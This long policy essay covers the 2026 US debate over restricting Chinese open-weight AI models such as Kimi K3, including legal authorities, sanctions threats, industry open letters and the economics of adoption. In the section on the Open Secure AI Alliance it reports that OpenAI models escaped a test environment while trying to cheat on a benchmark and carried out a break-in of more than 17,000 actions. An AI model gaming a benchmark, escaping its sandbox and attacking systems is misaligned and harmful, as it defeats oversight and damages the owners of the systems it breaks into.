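The essay is about Fable, a closed American model, but its argument seems stronger for open weights, because K3's weights are a published document that people can copy and study, while Fable's users buy a service. But the weights are also a working tool that can attack a computer network, and a court might be reluctant to treat them the same way as a book or a film. The essay cites no ruling that settles the question. A sanctions order that covered only payments to and contracts with Moonshot would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than one that prohibited possession of the weights.

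### Supply-chain rules and limits on hosting

The Commerce Department's supply-chain authority fits Chinese models better than the other powers officials considered. It comes from Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argued that the order was a poor basis for restricting Fable because it was designed for imports and requires the government to identify a foreign adversary. Neither requirement would be an obstacle to restricting a Chinese model. Axios did not say which authority the 2025 draft rules relied on, but its description of the rules matches this one.

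*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author used to lead AI diplomacy at the State Department, says Commerce could use this authority to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs. It cites two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce prohibited the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services and its software had privileged access to customers' computers. In January 2025 Commerce prohibited a whole category of technology for internet-connected vehicles from suppliers subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

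The reasoning about Kaspersky would apply well to Moonshot's own app and API, which send users' data to a Chinese company, but less well to K3 running on an American server. Antivirus software keeps receiving updates from its maker, whereas downloaded weights don't change and need no connection to China. The government would need evidence that the model itself was dangerous, for example because it contained a backdoor or wrote insecure code. Executive Order 13873 also relies on IEEPA, so an opponent could again raise the Berman Amendment.

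Rules on hosting would at least target companies that the government can find. K3 is too large for most small businesses to run themselves, so they would have to rent access. If Commerce barred the large American cloud companies from offering the model, many customers would lose access even though the file remained available. A ban would work less well for smaller models such as GLM-5.3, which many more companies could run on their own hardware.

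The executive order on liability would have worked through the same companies. Axios did not report which statute the order would have relied on, and it is unclear whether "host" meant only cloud providers or any company running a model on its own servers. The condition was harsh either way, because nobody can currently guarantee the security of a large language model, Chinese or American, and a cautious cloud company would have read the order as a ban. Microsoft, which said in 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it, now tells customers that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly and leaves the safety checks to them, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. The order would have moved that responsibility back to the host.

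The New York Times reported a possible cloud ban, but the published summary does not make clear whether officials meant to stop American cloud companies from renting computing power to Moonshot or from selling Chinese models to American customers. The first would make it harder for Moonshot to train and serve new models, but export rules were a doubtful basis for it because BIS had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. However, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that the administration issued rules on remote access to advanced chips in November. The second would resemble the hosting rules.

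None of these measures could recall weights that had already been released, and Tom's Hardware described how hard it would be to police the copies. A company can run its copy offline, where regulators cannot see it, or through a foreign subsidiary. It can also fine-tune the model on its own data or distil it into a new one, until it is hard to say whether the result is still Chinese. The government could put some pressure on Moonshot's own service through app stores and payment companies, but individual users could get around a block with a virtual private network, which hides their location.

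A ban would still affect companies that want to obey the law, including most of the commercially important customers, but it would have little effect on a criminal who wanted K3 for hacking. It would therefore do more to protect American developers' market than to improve cybersecurity, the purpose that supporters of restrictions gave. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* strongly favours action against Chinese developers but also predicts that a rushed ban would fail. It recommends public tests first, then standards, and only then restrictions on particular models and uses.

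### Pressure without a ban

A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the actual effort was "slower and more durable" than a ban. They mentioned government purchasing rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on American companies that used Chinese models. Another described a campaign to draw attention to possible backdoors and poor security in Chinese models, along with efforts to encourage American open models.

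Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had predicted something similar. He wrote that the aim would be to "create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". He thought the government should avoid frightening the largest cloud companies, because that would push startups to "sketchier providers". The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* connected his prediction with the Axios report. Ball worked for a company that stood to gain from such a policy, but his account of the incentives is convincing, because a regulator's warning can be enough to make a bank stop using a model, even without a law.

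*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other such ideas that circulated in July, including warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and summonses to appear before hostile congressional committees. Most would need little or no new legal authority. The government could choose which models its agencies used and write conditions into supplier contracts. A security advisory would not bind anyone, so a court would have less to strike down.

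Unlike an import rule, soft pressure could also affect copies that companies had already downloaded, since it works by persuading the companies to stop using them. The drawback is that companies can't appeal against general suspicion or know when they have done enough to satisfy the government. Investors had made the same complaint about the Fable episode a month earlier.

Warnings also need good evidence behind them. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because Commerce's leaders could not decide what to do. If the department wanted companies to act on its concerns, it could have started by publishing those results.

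### Bessent's threat of 22 July

Bessent spoke about Chinese models on two consecutive days. On Tuesday 21 July he told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but not intellectual property theft, and that it could sanction foreign companies that stole from American ones. He also claimed that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, MeriTalk reported. The same day he said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones and that officials would examine them in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

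On Wednesday Bessent made the threat more explicit in a post on X. He wrote that if Chinese firms engaged in covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". IIPLA's *Treasury Secretary Bessent Warns Chinese AI Firms of Sanctions* also quotes him as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". The same day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable but defended ordinary distillation as a legitimate technique.

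Bessent's threat was narrower than the ban Axios had described two days earlier. He tied it to how a company had trained its model, and said nothing about punishing a company for publishing weights or an American for downloading them. But the threat also raised a problem of proof, because adding a company to the Entity List requires specific facts about a threat to national security or foreign policy, and Bessent was describing a commercial wrong. *Regulate, Don't Ban* argued that a company with such a complaint should take it to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe intellectual property.

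Some commentators took the threat as settled policy, although officials agreed only in condemning theft and still disagreed about what to do. Uren wrote on 24 July that the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List and that the internal debate appeared to be over. This inference was reasonable, since several officials had spoken at once and in similar terms. SiliconANGLE wrote that sanctions would be the first time the United States had directly targeted Chinese model makers, but it had already added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025.

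### Who wanted what

A senior White House official told WIRED in late July that the debate was "an argument with ten sides". WIRED found little coordination between departments and expected the people with the most influence over Trump to decide the policy.

Bessent took perhaps the most aggressive position on Chinese AI, WIRED reported, although he had played almost no part in restricting Anthropic in June. He told colleagues that the United States and its allies needed to develop their own open-weight models faster or lose the race to China. His threat may have been partly a bargaining position, since he was also in charge of trade relations with China and Xi Jinping was due to visit the White House in September. The Treasury could impose sanctions, but Bessent could not put a company on the Entity List by himself, because Commerce chairs the committee that decides and the Treasury takes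 part only in some cases.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick controlled more of the relevant tools than anyone else, because his department runs both the Entity List and the supply-chain programme, but he seemed less eager to use them. When CAISI published its test of K3 on 23 July, he stressed that the model did worse than the leading American ones, and he had been talking to American developers about incentives to release open models. WIRED placed him in the middle. His record is hard to interpret, since a month earlier he had used export controls against Anthropic over a jailbreak.

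Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, took a harder line than Lutnick. He had helped write the June order on advanced models. He and his chief of staff focused on stopping Chinese developers from distilling American models. His office was one of the two that considered the security advisory in 2025. Kratsios, who ran the White House's science and technology office, made the most detailed accusations against Moonshot but defended open models in the same posts.

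David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March but could still reach the president directly, opposed restrictions. On 19 July he wrote that the leading closed developers wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Four days later he welcomed Lutnick's comments, writing "The Kimi Panic needs to stop." OpenAI and Anthropic had raised concerns about Chinese open models with officials, according to five people quoted in The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026).

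All these proposals went through Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross each took their departments' positions to her. WIRED reported that her decision was effectively final but did not say which side she favoured. A White House spokesperson said only that the administration was "doubling down on innovation" to widen America's lead.

According to the New York Times, Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick spent weeks debating how far to intervene. After the technology industry protested, the administration turned for the time being to making American models more competitive, and industry officials did not expect tough measures before Xi's visit. The dispute over Chinese models was still unresolved on 5 August, when a source told Axios that officials were negotiating it separately from the rules for American models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).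 In November officials were considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) described this as a way to discourage the use of those models without new restrictions.

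## The open letter of 24 July and who signed it

Organised opposition to these measures began on Wednesday 22 July, the day Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nearly 200 companies, mostly startups, wrote to the administration asking it not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft and their co-signers published the better-known letter, which was much less specific. It had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 within ten days.

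### The startups' letter of 22 July

The startups wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios through the newly formed Little Tech Association. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, relaying a Politico report, describes the letter as the first coordinated effort by Silicon Valley's wider startup community to influence the debate. The signatories wanted the United States to have leading open-weight models of its own and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide". They asked for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, an approach that Harry Godfrey, the association's executive director, called "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". The signatories included Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies, and Proton, a Swiss maker of encrypted email.

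The association argued that if Washington stopped American companies from downloading Chinese models, the models would still spread in other markets and American startups would become less competitive, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the association, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" and that the survivors would all have to spend money on Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. "Instantly" is probably an exaggeration, since startups that had already downloaded a model would still have their copies, though those renting K3 from a cloud company could lose it quickly.

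A White House official dismissed the reports of a ban as "baseless speculation" and denied that anyone had seriously discussed a blanket ban. The denial did not rule out any of the narrower measures that officials had discussed. The next day, 23 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that American firms should be allowed to use Chinese models and that claims of Chinese backdoors were a misconception, Tom's Hardware reported.

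### What the letter of 24 July asks for

Huang released *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July in his first post on X, which drew more than 11 million views (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, shared it the same day and wrote that open-weight models could strengthen American competitiveness "while protecting national security" (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). Huang got most of the attention, but Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter, and Shepard (2026) described a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*.

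The three-page letter opens with the open-source software movement of the 1980s, whose pioneers challenged the belief that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Open-source software now supports most of the internet and runs in US military systems, and the signatories think the country faces "a similar choice" with AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, read this as a warning to Washington not to over-restrict a new technology. But the story is about companies guarding their code and doesn't involve the government, so it supports openness in general better than it supports the case against any particular regulation.

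Nvidia and its co-signers then set out the economic benefits. Startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying "frontier-model prices for every task". Competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers lowers costs. Customers can keep control of their data, avoid depending on one supplier and own what they build on a model.

The letter's second half deals with risk. The signatories concede that nobody can recall published weights, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They also criticize closed models on safety grounds, arguing that outsiders cannot inspect them and that they create "single points of failure" when a few companies control them all.

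The letter's requests to policymakers take up only two paragraphs near the end. The signatories want startups and researchers to get more access to computing power, and government to invest in shared training assets (datasets, tools and ways of evaluating models). They ask government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and to consider how strong "application layers", the software built on top of models, could spread the use of AI through the economy. They also ask policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Where a company unlawfully extracts value from a closed model, they want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", not broad limits on distillation.

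Much of this was already official policy. The AI Action Plan backed open models and cheaper computing power, and Kratsios had defended ordinary distillation two days earlier. The disagreement was over restrictions, and the letter gives little detail about them.

### What the letter leaves out

The letter does not mention the White House, China, Moonshot or K3. It refers to "open models" without specifying their country of origin, and its closest reference to foreign competition is the warning about driving innovation overseas. Read literally, it is compatible with blocking Moonshot's models as long as American developers can still publish theirs. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) found the letter general enough to read in several ways and could not determine whether the signatories meant to allude to the Moonshot case.

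The startups, by contrast, explicitly defended Chinese models, and they wrote to named officials about a decision those officials were considering. Some signatories of the larger letter took the same view in interviews. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said a ban on Chinese models would "create an awful precedent", according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Her headline matches the views of Catasta and Huang, but it attributes to all the signatories a position that their letter never states.

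Defending Chinese technology in a letter about American leadership would have been awkward. On 17 July, Xi Jinping had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Lichtenberg pointed out that Xi was claiming openness for China while Huang was claiming it for American industry, and that Huang had called Chinese open models "excellent". Leaving China out of the letter also made it easier to sign for companies that disliked regulation but did not want to defend a Chinese competitor.

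The other large omission is a test for when a restriction would be justified. "Premature" implies that restrictions might be appropriate later, but the signatories don't explain what would have to change. They come closest with "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they don't specify how serious the harm must be or who should judge it. In 2024, NTIA had at least proposed setting thresholds. It admitted that proof of danger might come too late under its plan, and waiting for demonstrated harm makes that weakness worse.

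The signatories also made no commitments of their own, such as publishing a model, testing one before release or paying for the shared datasets. Signing therefore required little of them, so any conclusion drawn from the length of the list should be cautious.

### From 25 names to more than 270

News reports gave different numbers of signatories (25, 32, 77 and more than 150) because the list kept growing while the letter kept its original date. The first version had 25. Reuters' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) described them as Nvidia and two dozen others. They included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, as well as the French company Mistral and the German company Black Forest Labs.

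OpenAI's name appeared soon after publication. TechRadar saw it on the list when Google's was still missing. Tom's Hardware had reported that OpenAI was absent, but a reader commented under the article that the file on Nvidia's website now included the company. Axios reported that Google had also joined by Monday. Totals of 32, 77 and more than 150 signatories are consistent with counts from the following days. Willison gave a total of 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft announced on its own page for the letter that "more than 270" companies and organisations had signed as of 3 August.

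The August version of the letter from Nvidia and its co-signers is still dated 24 July and has 273 names. The number of independent supporters is slightly smaller, because the list includes Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, as well as IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat.

Amazon and the chipmaker AMD were not among the original 25 signatories but are on the August list. Willison had already named Amazon as a signatory on 2 August. Musk's AI company, xAI, is not named in either version, but SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, is on the August list. SpaceX had not signed on 24 July, when Musk reposted Huang's message and wrote "This has my full support", so early reports that he had endorsed the letter without signing it were correct at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that he was "glad to see this" before his company's name appeared, while Anthropic never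 signed.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Nvidia launched a second initiative, the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its members would build and share open tools for securing software and AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with some independence. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* also asks policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". The company warned that blanket restrictions would weaken defenders and leave them dependent on a few closed providers. But it said more than the letter did about what should accompany openness, calling for strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and quick repairs.

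Nvidia's main example was the break-in that Hugging Face had investigated with GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment while trying to cheat on a benchmark, and the attack involved more than 17,000 actions. Nvidia named GLM-5.2 but did not mention that it was Chinese or that its developer was on the Entity List. Yet the incident is a more concrete argument for keeping Chinese models available than anything in the letter.

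The alliance began with some practical contributions. Nvidia contributed NOOA, a research framework for building agents whose behaviour is easier to test and audit. SpaceX's AI division contributed a coding agent and announced plans to publish the weights of its Grok models. Other contributions were older, such as Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for storing weights, which prevents hidden code from running when a file is opened. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) announced on the first day that the foundation was joining.

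By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, according to Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. That day the Linux Foundation asked for comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposal drafted by an alliance working group. Organisations would confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI agents. The scheme would inform those affected, look for recurring failures and publish advice on preventing them. The proposal went beyond lobbying, and developers of closed models could usefully take part too.

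The alliance's membership partly overlaps with the letter's signatories. w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026), published on 28 July, named Microsoft, IBM, Palantir, Cisco and Hugging Face among the founders. By October, Nvidia's launch post listed Amazon among the "inaugural partners", although Nvidia had reported on 4 August that Amazon joined that day. Meta, Google, OpenAI and AMD signed the letter but were not on the alliance's October list.

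Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his company's answer to the letter late on 27 July. In another open letter the next day, *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which had just signed the letter on open weights. The two letters made different but compatible requests of the US government within five days, one about who can use a model and the other about how fast AI systems improve.

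### What the signatories sell

Axios observed that the way a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. The first 25 signatories fit this pattern very well. Tom's Hardware noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the model developers among them already published weights.

| Group | Among the first 25 | Examples of later signatories |
|---|---|---|
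| Chips and servers | Nvidia, Dell Technologies | AMD, Intel, Lenovo |
| Cloud and IT services | Microsoft, IBM | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave |
| Model developers | Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI, Reflection | OpenAI, Cohere, SpaceX |
| Sharing and comparing models | Hugging Face, Arena | GitHub, Ollama |
| Software and communications | Box, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Notion, SAP, Zoom |
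| Cybersecurity | CrowdStrike | Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | ARK Invest, General Catalyst |
| Non-profits and trade groups | American Innovators Network, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla | EleutherAI, Open Compute Project Foundation |
| Other industries | Mariana Minerals | Comcast, DoorDash, Uber |

Nvidia sells chips for running both open and closed models, but open-weight models often run on a business's own servers or in a smaller regional cloud. The owners of those machines are likely to buy from Nvidia because they have no chip programme of their own. Google and Amazon, by contrast, design their own AI chips, and Forlini reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, also want to depend on the company less. Huang said in January that open models already produced one in four tokens. Dell, AMD and Intel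 also gain from the demand for hardware to run them.

Nvidia also develops open-weight models, which gave it a reason to favor a ban on Chinese ones. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June, scored 47.7 on Artificial Analysis' index, against 53.9 for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6. A ban would have removed Nemotron's strongest rivals. Huang opposed one anyway, which suggests that he cared more about demand for chips than about Nemotron's market share.

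Microsoft rents out computing power and sells software that lets customers switch between models. Eight days before the letter, Fortune (2026) reported Nadella's argument that businesses were unwittingly passing their know-how to AI developers every time an employee corrected a model's work. He advised them to keep their data in private "learning environments" and avoid dependence on one provider by using "orchestration layers", both of which Microsoft sells. The letter's passages on lock-in, accumulated knowledge and application layers closely resemble this pitch, which fits Willison's account of who organised it. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* gave the bluntest commercial reading, arguing that Microsoft had realised it was better placed to coordinate many models than to resell OpenAI's. But Microsoft has also invested billions in OpenAI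 and Anthropic, and stands to lose part of that if cheap open models cut into their sales.

A general restriction on open-weight models would threaten the main product of Mistral, Arcee AI and the other developers that publish weights. A restriction on Chinese models alone might help them, since customers would need replacements. Because the letter did not mention nationality, these companies did not have to say publicly whether they supported the narrower restriction.

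Most of the software companies buy a model's output and resell it as part of a product, so they keep the difference when models get cheaper. Catasta told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", and that K3 had done very well at design in Replit's early tests. Reuters reported that Palantir's chief executive had argued that customers could control their costs by running open models in their own data centres. CrowdStrike has a more technical reason to want the weights, because it fine-tunes one of Nvidia's small open models to write search queries for security investigations. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own stakes in many companies that buy AI in the same way, and Y Combinator signed both letters.

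Google and OpenAI fit the pattern less well, since both earn money from closed models. The Next Web argued on 24 July that they and Anthropic had not signed because closed developers would gain most from a crackdown, but Google and OpenAI signed within days. Google has interests on both sides, as it also rents out computing power and regularly releases open models. OpenAI's motives are less clear, although Forlini suspected that it feared the government would decide which models companies could offer.

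Forlini was "not buying" the signatories' talk of democracy and American leadership, though she conceded that some of their concern was probably genuine. Her scepticism is a good reason to check their claims against evidence from people with less to gain, but it doesn't make the claims false. A company that spends heavily on AI is well placed to know what losing a cheaper supplier would cost it. The closed developers who warned officials about Chinese models also had a financial interest, because every customer who gave up K3 would need another model.

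## The economic argument: cost, competition and control

The signatories' financial interests don't determine whether their economic argument is right. Nvidia and its co-signers made the argument in three paragraphs, without figures or named users. They say open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They argue that policymakers should avoid premature restrictions because these would stifle that competition or drive innovation overseas.

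The argument counts against a ban on Chinese models in particular only if American models, open or closed, could not provide most of the same benefits, a claim the letter does not make.

### Prices and the companies that switched

Chinese open models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Park (2026), who listed DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 at $5.00. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Z.ai priced GLM-5.3-Flash in August at $0.15 for input and $0.50 for output. Comparing a lightweight model with a flagship overstates the saving for anyone who needs the flagship, and K3 was only moderately cheaper than its closest rivals.

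But many tasks don't need a flagship model. In *It's Time to Deploy*, Kummer had models look for warning signs in American companies' regulatory filings. GLM-5.2 found 68% of the signs on a reference list for $0.34 a run, while K3 found 64% for $2.24 through the API. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 73%. These results support the signatories' advice to match the model to the job.

In June 2026, the startup Lindy, which makes AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic to DeepSeek V4 to save money. Its bill from Anthropic had been larger than its payroll for over two dozen employees, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Lindy's founder said the DeepSeek model was ten times cheaper. Comment.io, a startup making a document editor for programmers, stayed with American models because its founder thought a cheaper one would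 mean weeks of fixing mistakes.

Larger companies mostly use Chinese models for particular tasks. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) quotes DoorDash's technology chief as saying that a Moonshot model gave "better quality" at a "cheaper cost". Cursor used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 coding agent. Nolan reported that Thomson Reuters had adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document review that previously ran on Claude. The legal technology company Harvey trained K3 further and said the result beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

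Airbnb is a less clear example than press coverage suggested. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, but in November 2026 Airbnb said its AI ran "overwhelmingly on US-origin models". Reuters reported that statement, and also that Qwen powered Airbnb's customer service agent, in an article carried by the Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. By then, Airbnb had reason to play down its use of Qwen because officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI.

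### How widespread the use was

The most quoted adoption figures come from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send work to hundreds of models. Minevich's *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026) compared it to the Nielsen ratings for television. Ramp, which helps businesses manage spending, instead tracks what its customers pay for. In *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), Ramp economist Ara Kharazian used payments to "model-serving platforms", which offer many models including Chinese ones, as a rough proxy for open-model use. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) updated the figure for August. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) reported a Bloomberg estimate.

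| Measure | Period | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of business tokens on OpenRouter | First half of 2025 | 4.5% | Park |
| The same | Highest week up to early July 2026 | 46% | Park |
| Chinese models' share of US companies' tokens on OpenRouter | July 2026 | About 60% | eWeek |
| Chinese models' share of all OpenRouter tokens | August 2026 | Over 60% | Minevich |
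| Chinese models' share of Hugging Face downloads | Study from March 2026 | 41% | Sataua |
| AI-buying businesses that pay for a model-serving platform | August 2026 | 6.4% | Ramp |

The OpenRouter figures show fast growth, but they exaggerate how much of the American market Chinese developers had won. Cheap models attract bulk work, so they gain tokens faster than revenue. If 60% of tokens went to models that cost a tenth as much as the rest, those models would earn only 13% of the revenue. OpenRouter's data also omits purchases made directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The 46% and 60% figures are hard to reconcile, since both supposedly describe business use around early July. Either the share jumped within days or the news organisations counted differently.

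Ramp's figure includes companies that use the platforms only for closed models, but misses those that run downloaded weights on their own servers. The companies it counts spent a median of $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median AI-buying business, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Most were therefore adding cheap models to American ones, and Lindy's complete switch was unusual.

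Hugging Face downloads measure developers' interest better than commercial use, because a company may download a file once and use it for a year, while an automated system may download it every day. ThePrint published figures from the ATOM Project, an American coalition for open AI, in which Qwen had 385.3 million cumulative downloads and Meta's Llama 346.2 million. In early 2024 Llama had led Qwen by 10.6 million downloads to half a million.

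Another popular statistic, that 80% of startups use Chinese models, is much weaker. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80% of the open-source AI startups that pitched to his firm built on Chinese models, according to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026). His estimate left out startups that used only closed models. eWeek gave the figure as 80% of developers worldwide who use open-source tools, and Senator Cotton's office cited a report that "nearly 80% of U.S. startups" build on Chinese models. These broader versions probably go back to Casado's estimate.

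### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Anyone can download K3, but running it takes a lot of hardware. At half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, and the actual download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Maren (2026), in *Kimi K3 Self-Hosting vs API in 2026*. Nvidia's older H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 19 of them to hold the weights and working memory. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, recommends at least eight newer chips, which have more memory and can calculate directly with four-bit numbers. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for serving K3 efficiently.

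Dugan, who works for the cloud company DigitalOcean, priced a server with eight AMD chips at $27,800 a month. Kummer rented eight Nvidia B300 chips for $56.79 an hour, or about $41,500 for a full month. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so a customer would have to generate 1.9 billion a month before the cheaper server saved money. The same division gives the break-even points for other suppliers, counting only output tokens:

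| Alternative to self-hosting K3 | Price per million output tokens | Break-even, $27,800 server | Break-even, $41,500 server |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 from Moonshot or DigitalOcean | $15 | 1.9 billion tokens a month | 2.8 billion |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30 | 0.9 billion | 1.4 billion |
| Claude Fable 5 | $50 | 0.6 billion | 0.8 billion |

The comparison with closed models favors K3 too much, because K3 tends to use more tokens for the same work. Artificial Analysis' test costs allow a rough correction, since the same tests cost 1.4 times as much on Sol as on K3 and 2.3 times as much on Fable. On that basis, running K3 on the cheaper server costs less than using Sol above about 1.3 billion K3 tokens a month, and less than using Fable above about 0.8 billion. Neither estimate includes engineers' pay or a spare server.

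Dugan estimated that a heavy user might generate 50 million tokens a month, which would cost at most $750 through the API. It would take about 40 such users to justify the server. The hardware can handle that load. Kummer's machine produced up to 5,240 output tokens a second, so it broke even at about a fifth of its capacity and cost only $3.01 per million tokens when fully used. But it was idle for so much of his own testing that each token cost about 14 times the API price. Self-hosting therefore suits a company with a constant queue of documents to process, but makes little financial sense for an office that sends a few questions during the day.

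A smaller company would normally rent K3 by the token from an American host. DigitalOcean charged the same price as Moonshot, so its customers could choose where their data went but did not save money.

### Competition and its losers

In theory, anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, and hosts will undercut each other. Moonshot's prices for K3 left plenty of room to do so. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) estimated that a busy cloud company could serve K3 to coding agents on B300 chips for $0.10 per million tokens, input and output combined. Moonshot's lowest rate, for input the system had recently processed, was $0.30 per million.

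Moonshot's licence limits this competition because large hosts need Moonshot's agreement. In August the company was seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earned from K3, according to a Reuters report that Nolan summarised. A host that pays that share has less room to cut prices, so the signatories' claim about competition among cloud companies applies better to models with permissive licences.

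Developers of open models competed with one another for users. Tunguz (2025) found that DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from nearly 80% in early 2025 to 40% later that year as Qwen and other Chinese models grew. He also found that even very large price differences moved only some customers away from closed models.

It is harder to tell whether open models also pushed down American prices. In his analysis of the June data, Kharazian cited the lack of broad price cuts as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic were not losing much business. By the August update, both had announced cuts, and the average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens had fallen from $1.15 in March to $0.68. Ramp attributed little of the fall to open models because so few businesses used them. Their low use is a good reason to doubt that mass switching caused the fall, but suppliers may also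 cut prices to stop customers from leaving. Competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, and customers switching to the two companies' cheaper models, could also explain much of the fall.

Critics of Chinese models see low prices as a threat to American developers, which sell closed models to recover the cost of building them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depended on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. If customers refuse to pay for the best model, its developer may have less to spend on the next one. Ramp's data give some support to this worry, as Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4% of business spending on Anthropic's models.

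However, one cannot welcome price competition and also expect developers to keep their margins. The objection would be stronger if Chinese companies were selling below cost to drive rivals out. DeepSeek's accounts suggest that its prices at least cover its running costs. Its API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, Nolan reported, although the company as a whole lost 715 million yuan (about $106 million). American developers had not lost many customers by then either. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose to 43.8% in August.

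### Control, support and future versions

The signatories' claim about control is strongest for companies that run the weights themselves. As Kummer points out, nobody can withdraw the model from these companies, change it without notice or limit how often they use it. Customers had just seen why that might matter in June, when Fable 5 was shut down for 18 days.

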